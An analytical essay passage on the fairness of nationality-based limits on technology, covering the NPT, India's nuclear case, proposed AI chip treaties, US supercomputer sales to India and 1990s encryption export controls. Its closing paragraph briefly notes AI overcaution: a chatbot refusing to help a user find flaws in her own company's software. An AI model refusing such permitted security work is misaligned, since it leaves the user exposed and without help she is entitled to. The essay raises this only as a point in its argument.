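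Clement Attlee, Churchill's successor, argued that Britain was entitled to American help with a new atomic project because it had given up its own during the war. Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, records Attlee's complaint that the Americans cooperated on uranium, which benefited them, but much less on matters that would benefit Britain. President Harry Truman replied that the "full and effective cooperation" he had promised in writing in 1945 covered only basic science.

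American officials did have security reasons for the Act. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist on the wartime project, had spied for the Soviet Union, and news of the spy ring broke while Congress was debating the bill. Officials also feared that an enemy could easily attack or capture nuclear plants in Britain. But the Act did not stop Britain or the Soviet Union from building a bomb. British ministers secretly decided to build one in January 1947, and Britain tested it in October 1952. The Soviet Union had tested its first in 1949, with help from secrets that Klaus Fuchs had passed on before the Act existed.

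Britain recovered some American cooperation by bargaining. It was receiving half of the newly available uranium ore, more than it could use, while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 it gave up much of that ore and its say over the use of the bomb in exchange for information in nine agreed areas. Full cooperation came only in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and Soviet satellites had alarmed Washington. Congress then allowed the sharing of weapons designs, but only with allies that had already made substantial progress in developing nuclear weapons on their own.

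### What the treaty asks of each side

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which opened for signature in 1968, divides its members into nuclear-weapon states, which exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and all others. The first group consists of the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, and no country can join it by testing a device later.

| Article | The five nuclear-weapon states | Every other member |
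|---|---|---|
| I and II | Must not hand over nuclear weapons or help other states to make them | Must not make or acquire them, or seek help in doing so |
| III | Need not accept inspection themselves | Must accept inspection of all their nuclear material |
| IV | Have a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and must help others to use it | Have the same right and a claim to that help |
| VI | Must negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and to disarm | Must join in negotiations on general disarmament |

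The inspectors come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that nuclear material in power stations and laboratories has not gone into weapons. Article III also allows exporters to supply such material to states without nuclear weapons only if the agency can inspect it.

Article IV calls peaceful nuclear energy an "inalienable right" that states hold "without discrimination". The difficulty, which AI shares, is that the centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. Iran cites the article to defend its enrichment plants. Iran's critics reply that the right extends only to states that keep their other promises.

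The promise to disarm is much weaker than the promise not to acquire weapons. Article VI sets no deadline, specifies no number of warheads and contains nothing that inspectors could check. A member may leave the treaty on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

### What could justify the inequality?

Consent is the most obvious difference from the McMahon Act. The treaty has 191 parties, each of which chose to join and may withdraw. But the consent came from governments, some of which their people had not chosen. Iran ratified the treaty in 1970, under the Shah, before most Iranians alive today were born. Staying out has also become harder. Since 1992 the main suppliers have generally refused to sell reactors or fuel to countries that do not accept full inspection, so a state that does not join gives up most nuclear trade.

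Nuclear war is dangerous enough to give even an unwilling state a reason to accept some limit on the spread of nuclear weapons. A war between any two nuclear-armed countries could kill millions of people who live in neither. Five such countries form 10 pairs that could fight, nine form 36, and thirty would form 435. More nuclear states therefore mean more chances of war, even if the newcomers are no more reckless than the first five. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear states by 1975. There are nine today, though this is probably due in part to American promises to defend allies such as Japan and Germany.

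This argument supports limiting the number of nuclear states, but the only reason it provides for favouring those that tested first is that nobody could make them give up their weapons. Fairness would require treating their position as temporary, which is why the disarmament promise matters so much to the other members.

For most members of the treaty, the main benefit is their neighbours' promise not to build nuclear weapons. Argentina and Brazil each gain a great deal from knowing that the other isn't building a bomb. They would have reason to exchange these promises, and to want inspectors to check them, even if the five recognised nuclear states offered nothing. Critics who describe the treaty only as a deal between strong and weak states leave this out.

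Inspection also makes the treaty fairer than most nationality limits. Except for the five nuclear-weapon states, a member's standing depends on what it does with its nuclear material, so the same basic rules apply to a Ghanaian reactor and a Swedish one. A state under suspicion can clear itself by admitting inspectors. Iranian physicists had no such way to clear themselves at the Dutch nuclear sites in 2008.

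But inspection works only if governments respect the results. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes the dispute over Iran at this spring's conference of the treaty's members. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Iran objected that two nuclear-armed states, the United States and Israel, had attacked nuclear sites that were under inspection. Both complaints are serious. If a government hides material, its neighbours lose the assurance they were promised. But governments also have less reason to cooperate with inspectors if they expect to be bombed whatever they reveal.

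### India's objection

India helped start negotiations for the nuclear treaty in the 1960s, then refused to sign the result. Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to the prime minister, made the best-known statement of India's case in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), published after India tested five nuclear devices that May.

Singh asked why nuclear weapons should be considered safe when five powers held them but dangerous when India did. He saw no reason why deterrence should fail in Asia if it works for the West. India had fought a border war with China in 1962, and China tested its first bomb two years later. India sought international guarantees and found none, while other countries' nuclear weapons protected Japan, South Korea and most of Europe. In 1995 the treaty's members extended it indefinitely. Singh thought this made the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states permanent,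 and he called the arrangement "a sort of international nuclear apartheid".

The objection to the cut-off date is hard to answer. China qualified by testing in 1964, but India can never qualify because it first tested in 1974. Nothing about the two governments' conduct or needs explains the difference. Singh was also right that the treaty offered India little protection from the neighbour it feared most.

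His remedy is less convincing. If every state with a dangerous neighbour may build a bomb, Pakistan may too, and it tested its own about two weeks after India did. Each government was responding to a threat, and each increased the threat to the other. India had also weakened the system of peaceful nuclear help by making the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Singh blamed China for arming Pakistan in "flagrant violation" of the treaty, but China joined the treaty only in 1992, after it had given much of that help.

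The word "apartheid" also overstates the likeness to racial oppression. South Africans could not leave apartheid, whereas India stayed outside the treaty and broke none of its terms. Ordinary Indians who needed electricity had the best claim to complain about India's exclusion, since they lost foreign reactors and fuel over a decision about weapons.

### The 2008 exemption

India's 1974 nuclear test led exporting countries to form what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on common rules for nuclear sales. On 6 September 2008, its 45 members exempted India from the rule that a buyer must open all its nuclear facilities to inspection. According to *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008), India had offered to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, admit inspectors to the civilian plants, continue its halt on testing, and control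 its exports. Suppliers could then sell it equipment and fuel for the inspected plants. India's prime minister welcomed the end of "decades long isolation" in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008).

The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF 2008), one of the critics, said that the exemption violated the treaty's rules and that the United States had strong-armed six governments that opposed it. Whether the exemption violated the treaty is uncertain. It kept the inspections that Article III requires for material a supplier sells. But the treaty still defines India as a state without nuclear weapons, and Article I forbids the five nuclear-weapon states to help such a state make them "in any way". Imported fuel for power stations could free India's own scarce uranium for bombs. India planned to open 14 of its 22 power reactors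 to inspectors and keep the other eight closed to them.

India's exemption can be defended as a reward for its conduct. India had a good record of keeping its nuclear technology from other countries, whereas Pakistan's Abdul Qadeer Khan had sold centrifuges to three countries. Inspecting some Indian plants was also better than inspecting almost none. But Brazil and South Africa had accepted inspection of all their nuclear facilities to get the same trade, and South Africa had dismantled six finished bombs. They could fairly object that India got this trade without giving up its weapons.

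The suppliers strengthened the objection by writing the exemption for India alone. They published no criteria that Pakistan or Israel could try to meet, so outsiders could not tell how much the decision rested on India's restraint and how much on its value to Washington as a counterweight to China. After decades of condemning the division between nuclear haves and have-nots, India helped maintain it by agreeing not to transfer enrichment technology to states that lacked it.

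### The promise to disarm

The treaty's five recognized nuclear states together have fewer weapons than they once did. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has roughly 12,000 now, mostly because the United States and Russia dismantled old ones. But the last treaty limiting those two countries' long-range weapons, New START, has expired, and China is adding to its arsenal.

The treaty's members meet about every five years to review it. In May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. The immediate cause was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. But Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states had already worked together to remove specific commitments on their own weapons. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the deleted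 passages included criticism of the expansion of arsenals and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the five they were wrong to expect other states to keep their promises while neglecting their own.

The failure of the five recognized nuclear states to disarm does not free the treaty's other members to build weapons. It would if the treaty were only an exchange with the five, just as a tenant may withhold rent from a landlord who never repairs the roof. But Brazil also made its promise to Argentina, which has kept its side, and an American failure to disarm does not cancel that promise. The failure does undermine the moral standing of the five. They can still ask others not to build weapons, because the danger is real, but they can't present their own privilege as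 a stage on the way to equality.

### Does peaceful help spread weapons?

Article IV rests on the hope that countries can share the benefits of nuclear technology without spreading the bomb. If they can't, keeping Article IV's promise of help defeats the treaty's purpose. Political scientists have tested whether such help spreads the bomb by comparing countries that received it with those that did not.

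In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to finish one, especially if they also faced a military threat. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk. Fuhrmann concluded that no kind of nuclear assistance is completely safe.

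Kroenig (2009) studied more dangerous help in *Importing the Bomb*, such as bomb designs and plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Such help saves a government years of failed experiments. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and one small research reactor. France then built it a larger reactor and a plutonium plant, supplied a weapon design, and let Israeli observers attend French tests. By 1967 Israel could assemble a bomb. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and China for similar help, but both refused, and Egypt never built a bomb.

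Three of the nine countries that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000 had received such help: Israel, China and Pakistan. In Kroenig's statistical analysis, countries that received it were more likely to get the bomb. But the other six managed without it, so refusing to share can delay a determined and capable state without stopping it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2010), Kroenig considers help with an ordinary power reactor less of a threat.

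Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, tested the treaty's bargain most directly. They examined the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, the most widely available source of nuclear help, from 1971 to 2006. Countries that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes mining, enriching and reprocessing uranium, were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. The IAEA, which also inspects for diversion of nuclear material, was therefore helping some governments acquire relevant skills.

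These correlations may exaggerate the effect of the help. A government that already wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for a reactor, so its ambition may explain both the request and the later weapons programme. Researchers can adjust for visible motives, such as a hostile neighbour, but not for a secret plan.

Other researchers doubt that the overall risk is large. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* reports that countries with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, by Nicholas Miller, attributes this to outside pressure. A power programme makes a country better able to build a bomb, but it also attracts scrutiny from foreign intelligence agencies and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. Hymans (2011) argues that civil cooperation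 can often hamper a developing country's capacity to build weapons.

The two groups' findings can both be true because they measured different things. A country can sign an agreement or train scientists without ever running a power station. Suppose help doubles a country's chance of starting a weapons programme, from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100. That is a real danger, but 98 of every 100 recipients still want only electricity or medical isotopes. The evidence is a good reason to withhold enrichment plants but a poor one to withhold radiotherapy machines. Refusing all help, as the McMahon Act did, also gives up the inspections and leverage that come with supplying it.

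### An inspection treaty for AI chips

Several writers want a similar bargain for AI. The most detailed version, Belfield's (2024) *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts advanced chips in the place of uranium. Each country would regulate its companies' largest training runs, starting at about 10^26 computing operations. An International AI Agency would check that the national rules worked, and only countries that passed could import the best chips, under a Secure Chips Agreement. The agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, as the IAEA does with nuclear technology.

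Inspectors would begin with a registry that gave every advanced chip its own number. They would follow chips from sale to sale and make random visits to data centres to count the chips there. Later, they could send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with a secret training run would fail to answer in time, and the inspector would learn that it was in use but not what it was doing. Belfield argues that chips are in one way easier to control than nuclear goods. Each item on the nuclear suppliers' dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an AI chip depend on one to three companies.

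A Secure Chips Agreement would be much fairer than the American plan of January 2025. Under the American plan, Poland had no published test it could pass to leave the middle tier. Under the agreement, Poland and, in principle, China could earn full access by regulating their own companies. The proposal becomes less equal when Belfield adds a joint project, led by the United States with its allies, to train the most advanced models. Belfield's plan puts agreements with adversaries last. If countries outside the project could import chips but had no part in frontier training, a small group of states would again hold a privileged position.

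Unlike the NPT, an AI treaty also could not exempt its most powerful members from inspection. The NPT was designed mainly to stop more countries from getting the bomb, so inspecting Sweden and Brazil made sense. Under an AI treaty, inspectors who visited Kenya but not California would miss most of the danger.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute avoid this problem in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition whose members all limit the size of their training runs, with inspectors tracking the chips. People could keep using existing models that are safe. The leading countries would give up the most, which makes the proposal fairer than the NPT but probably harder to get signed.

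### Can a treaty control something people can copy?

Inspectors can track plutonium because a kilogram of it can be in only one place. They can weigh it, seal its container and notice if some is missing. Someone can copy a model's weights to a thousand places without changing the original. Even the weights of a model as large as Kimi K3 would fit on a single ordinary hard disk, so no inspector could confirm that a country had no copy.

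A treaty could still govern the making of new models, which takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. It could also limit how many copies anyone runs at once, because each needs its own hardware, so chips are a sensible thing to trade. But Belfield warns that the case weakens if better methods let developers train strong models with fewer chips or spread the work over many small sites.

A run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days, running at 40% of their top speed. If better methods cut the computing needed for the same ability by two-thirds every year, about 1,100 chips would be enough after three years, and a government could hide those in an office building. The treaty would then have to lower its threshold every year, which would bring more universities and ordinary companies under inspection each time.

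Scher and colleagues would therefore also forbid some research, including work that would make the limits impossible to check. The limits may not last without such a ban, but it moves the treaty from controlling objects to controlling what people may study. This would raise the questions that troubled the Dutch courts, although a ban that applied to everyone would not single out Iranians.

Copying also changes what poorer countries would be giving up. Few of the states that signed the NPT could have built a bomb soon, so most lost little by promising not to. But an AI version of Article I would probably have to stop developers from publishing the weights of their most dangerous future models. Kenya would then lose something it gets for free today, in exchange for safety and a promise of supervised access.

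Kenya would be unwise to accept that promise if, like Article VI, it had no deadline and no penalty for breaking it. The leading countries could instead admit inspectors to their own largest data centres before asking anyone else to sign. They could also reserve a fixed share of computing power for other members, and the treaty's limits on publishing model weights could end automatically if they stopped supplying it. Releasing a dangerous model would harm Kenyans too, so this penalty could safely apply only to models that inspectors had judged less dangerous.

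## US limits on foreign supercomputers and encryption

In the 1980s India wanted to buy an American supercomputer to study the monsoon, but its nuclear programme led US officials to argue for years over whether to sell it one. In the 1990s the US government restricted the encryption that American companies could sell abroad. Both limits were based mainly on location, and both are old enough for their long-term effects to be visible.

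### The Cray sale

American officials had good reason to hesitate before selling supercomputers abroad. The Wisconsin Project, which campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, writes in *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* that engineers invented supercomputers mainly to design American atomic and hydrogen bombs. The machines can simulate the shock wave that detonates a warhead and the forces on a missile from launch to impact. India had already tested a nuclear device and had close ties to the Soviet Union.

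The Americans first wanted their own staff to operate the computer and make surprise inspections. India saw this as infringing its sovereignty and showed interest in a Japanese model. By late 1986 American negotiators had reportedly dropped the demand, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

In October 1987 the United States and India agreed on the sale of a Cray Research XMP-14 supercomputer for $20 million. India had asked for the XMP-24, which had two processors instead of one. The sale was the first of such an advanced American computer to a non-Western country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. An Indian minister assured parliament that the smaller machine met the country's needs and used the same type of processor, but confirmed that the larger one was "not considered releasable" (Rajya Sabha, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer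 from U.S.A*, 1987).

A second sale failed in December 1992, when India gave up on a $10 million computer that Cray had built for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. US officials had spent two years disputing how to keep the computer from being used for weapons. By the time India gave up, the technology was 11 years old and Cray could not find another buyer, according to a 1993 news report by Stuart Auerbach, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021).

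### Did denial create India's supercomputers?

India had meanwhile built its own supercomputer, PARAM. Its maker, the state-funded Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), opened in August 1988, ten months after the United States had agreed to sell India the XMP-14, though C-DAC's *Supercomputing in India* says the government founded C-DAC because the United States had denied India a supercomputer.

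In *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*, L. M. Patnaik, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Science, attributes PARAM to both the delay in getting the Cray and a firm belief that India had the talent to develop its own technology. Other Indian institutes, including the country's main atomic research centre, started similar projects at about the same time. The second Cray dispute came too late to explain PARAM's creation, but PARAM may help explain why India walked away from the second Cray.

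The technology was also becoming easier to copy. Cray relied on a few very fast, specialised processors, while C-DAC linked up to 256 cheap ones that worked on parts of a problem at the same time. C-DAC delivered the full machine in 1991, after three years and about $12 million. It had developed everything except the chips, which it imported. Its next model used processors from Intel, an American company, even though the United States was withholding the finished supercomputer that C-DAC's machines were replacing.

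Auerbach reported that the latest PARAM cost $350,000 and was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy. This probably overstates PARAM's performance. The first model had a theoretical peak of a billion calculations a second, but Patnaik says it managed only 100 to 200 million in real use. Buyers also had to adapt their own programs to it. Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray* quoted a former C-DAC engineer who had gone to work for Cray's new owner and who compared the difference between a Cray and PARAM to that between "a product and a prototype". The article also reported that India's weather centre planned to buy another Cray.

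The US denial probably gave the PARAM project urgency and political support, but India had the engineers and ambition to build supercomputers anyway. Cray's complaint that the US government had created a competitor is therefore only partly right, though PARAM did find buyers in Canada, Britain, Germany and Russia.

Gary Milhollin, the Wisconsin Project's director, considered PARAM proof that the policy had worked, because it had forced India to make do with its own machine. He argued that someone's ability to make a pistol is no reason to sell him an AK-47. This is a fair answer to the claim that denying access is pointless whenever a substitute exists, since a worse substitute may slow a weapons designer down.

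But by denying exports, the United States also lost some control over how India used supercomputers. The Cray at the weather centre came with conditions, and staff there turned away scientists who wanted to use it for urgent work on a combat aircraft and missiles, according to the Times of India. India could use its own PARAM for any purpose. The delay was also short. In 1994, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Made in America?*, IBM installed a faster supercomputer at the same institute in Bangalore under a Commerce Department licence.

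### Forty-bit keys

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. An attacker without the key can try every possible number, which takes longer when the key is longer. A one-bit key has two possible values, and each further bit doubles the total. A 128-bit key has 88 more bits than a 40-bit key, so trying every possibility takes about 300 million billion billion (2^88) times as long.

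In the mid-1990s, American companies could sell 128-bit encryption at home but could generally export mass-market software only with 40-bit keys. In *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, reported that it could find no specific analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was most likely a political compromise.

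The encryption rule had exceptions for banks, for Canada and for companies under American control, so access depended partly on who owned the company. An engineer at Ford's German subsidiary could usually get strong encryption from an American supplier, while one at BMW could not count on it. This distinction could also hurt American companies. Intruders apparently copied files from the Chinese customer-support office of one multinational. Encryption would have reduced the damage, but the rules made it hard to install because the site was Chinese-owned.

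Researchers soon showed how weak 40-bit keys were. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, in France, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to break one in eight days. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did it in the same time with a single $83,000 computer. A year later Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, took three and a half hours to decrypt a message that read "This is why you should use a longer key." Goldberg (1997) explained in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* that he had used about 250 idle university machines to test 100 billion keys an hour.

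| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at Goldberg's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 11 hours |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 82 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 3.9 × 10^23 years |

Foreign customers were therefore getting a much worse product under the same name. Netscape, which made one of the most popular browsers, sold a version with strong encryption in American shops and offered one with weak encryption for download worldwide. Few users could have judged the difference. Relying on weak encryption may let a thief read a foreigner's credit card number, whereas being refused a fast computer only leaves them with less computing power.

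The limits also left many Americans with weak encryption. The weakly encrypted version of Netscape's browser became much more common in the United States than the strong one because downloading it was so convenient. Other companies found it too expensive to develop, market and support two versions of their products, so they sold the weak one everywhere.

### What the intelligence agencies wanted

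The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, and strong encryption makes them unreadable. Its deputy director, Barbara McNamara, told Congress in March 1999 that ending most export controls on encryption would prevent timely intelligence gathering, according to the USIS Washington File's *NSA Official on Encryption Export Control Legislation* (1999). Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council's committee that they would inevitably lose some of their ability to listen in, and the controls were meant to delay this. Licensing also let the government examine each product closely before it went abroad.

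The committee thought the controls had significantly slowed the spread of encryption. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and few foreign companies offered encryption built into ordinary software. Separate security programs were easy to find, and one survey had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, but most people don't bother to install them. A careless smuggler or a junior official in a hostile government might well have used whatever software came with his computer.

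However, the most important targets could escape, because major powers designed their own encryption, which was practically unbreakable. The committee also noted that few Americans used encryption either, so its rarity abroad might have been due more to indifference than to the law.

In 2000, after pressure to loosen its rules, the government allowed companies to export strong encryption to most countries. Courts in California and Ohio had let people challenge the rules on the grounds that source code is protected speech, and Congress had considered bills to relax them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

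### The weak keys return in 2015

Websites and browsers kept the weakened encryption after the rule changed. Many servers retained "export-grade" settings so they could still communicate with old software. In 2015 researchers discovered two ways to force modern browsers to use them.

A browser and a website normally agree on the strongest encryption that both support. In the first attack, called FREAK, an attacker between them, for example on a shared wireless network, asks the website for an export-grade key and passes it to the browser. A programming error made many browsers accept this key even though they had not asked for it.

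The 512-bit key belonged to a different kind of encryption from the 40-bit keys. This kind needs much longer keys to be safe, because part of the key is public and an attacker can calculate the secret part from it. Mathematicians first broke a 512-bit key of this kind in 1999. *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017) reported that by 2015 it took a few hours on rented computers. Many servers reused the same key for days, so one calculation could expose many visitors.

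When the researchers announced FREAK on 3 March 2015, 36.7% of the secure web servers that browsers trusted would accept export-grade keys, according to Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015). Among the million most popular web addresses, 9.6% of secure servers would. The NSA's website was among those affected. Most mobile and desktop browsers had the error.

The second attack, Logjam, exploited a flaw in the design of the security protocol. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) found that it worked on 8.4% of secure sites among the top million and on 3.4% of all trusted servers. Most of the vulnerable servers relied on the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of calculation on that number, the researchers could break a connection in about a minute. They write that the key sizes had been chosen so that only the NSA could break them.

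That advantage could never have lasted. Suppose an agency has 1,000 times as much computing power as a criminal gang, and computers double in speed every 18 months. The gang will reach the agency's original power after ten doublings, or 15 years, even if nobody finds a better method of attack. It will then be able to break keys that were chosen so that only the agency could break them.

These percentages measure how many servers were exposed, not how many were attacked. The 1990s export rule was only one cause of the exposure. Programmers made the errors that let FREAK work, and website owners had had 15 years to switch off the old settings. But those settings existed only because of the rule, and they endangered American users as much as foreign ones.

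### Does a good aim excuse a limit that fails?

Any nationality limit burdens innocent people, and its defenders usually justify this by pointing to a greater harm that it prevents. That justification fails if the limit prevents no harm, however important its aim. Similarly, a doctor's wish to cure cancer doesn't justify giving patients a drug that makes them ill and has no effect on tumours.

European courts similarly ask whether a restriction is suitable for achieving its aim before they consider whether a milder one would do. The Dutch appeal court, for instance, treated the ineffectiveness of the ban on Iranian students as a reason against it. The Cairo Review's essay on AI likewise observes that the security argument for restricting chips and models assumes that the restrictions work.

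Officials have to act before they know the results, so a limit can be reasonable when a government adopts it even if it later turns out to have achieved nothing. This excuses the officials who set the 40-bit limit in 1992 more than those who still defended it in 1997, when a student could break a 40-bit key in a few hours. The government could have learned from each public demonstration that the limit was increasingly harming ordinary foreign users without harming its most capable targets.

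Some people would refuse to sell a supercomputer to a weapons laboratory even if the laboratory could easily buy one elsewhere. In a well-known 1973 example from Bernard Williams, George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought George could still have good reason to refuse, because people are specially responsible for what they do themselves.

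A state can have a similar reason not to take part in another country's bomb project, even if its refusal wouldn't delay the bomb. But this reason applies only to sales that would make the state a participant. Letting a Brazilian shopkeeper use strong encryption to protect her customers' card numbers would not have involved the United States in building a weapon, so refusing her that encryption could be justified only if the refusal had some benefit.

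### What a delay is worth

A temporary limit can be worthwhile if it keeps a dangerous tool from an enemy long enough for the defenders to protect themselves. The National Research Council's committee took this view in 1996, when it recommended relaxing the controls on encryption without abolishing them, to "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adapt.

The agencies seem to have adapted to keys much longer than the export rule allowed. Adrian and colleagues can't prove it, but they argue that leaked documents are consistent with the NSA having learned to break 1,024-bit keys, which would let it read the traffic of about two-thirds of a common type of private network.

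Weak encryption may also have helped the NSA stop an attack that the public has never heard about. A government can't always reveal such a success without telling its enemies how it listens, so critics who say that the 40-bit rule achieved nothing claim more than they know. But the rule may also have done harm that the public doesn't know about, because foreign intelligence services could read weakly encrypted messages too, including those that American companies sent to their partners abroad.

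An independent group with access to the secrets can weigh both sides of the argument. Thirteen of the 16 members of the National Research Council's committee had security clearances, and they concluded that classified material was not essential to the general debate. They took the agencies' needs seriously and still found the existing limits too strict. Their conclusion is better evidence than an official's assurance that the public would agree if it knew what he knew, though it does not settle whether every part of the policy was wrong.

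The committee proposed making 56-bit encryption easy to export. Stronger products could go to approved companies that agreed to provide readable copies of their messages when legally required. This was a form of vetted access, though foreign companies might reasonably have disliked giving American officials that power. The 56-bit threshold soon became outdated. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in under three days. A limit meant to delay access needs frequent review, because the protection it leaves to ordinary users can disappear faster than officials expect.

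Delaying India's access to a better computer would also have been more useful if diplomats had used the time to persuade India to give up nuclear testing. They didn't succeed, and India tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

### Software that a company can switch off

Encryption software was especially hard to control because anyone could copy it. The National Research Council pointed out that a single program taken abroad could be copied without limit, and that the hostile states of most interest to American intelligence were the least likely to obey the law against copying. Open-weight AI models are hard to control for the same reason.

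A closed model is different because its developer can withdraw and restore it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Anthropic could also improve the model's safeguards for everyone at once, without waiting for thousands of website owners to change their settings. A brief restriction can give the developer time to make repairs, and it leaves no weakened code behind when it ends. The failure of the encryption rule is therefore weak evidence that limits on closed models will fail.

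Even so, a developer can't take back answers a model has already given, or remove the skills a rival model has learned from them. And the delay lasts only until someone publishes a similar model. Weakening a closed model for some users is usually less harmful than weakening their encryption, since a chatbot that refuses to write an attack does not expose its user to thieves. But if it also refuses to help her find flaws in her own company's software, it leaves her more exposed to attack, much like the foreign customer with a 40-bit key.
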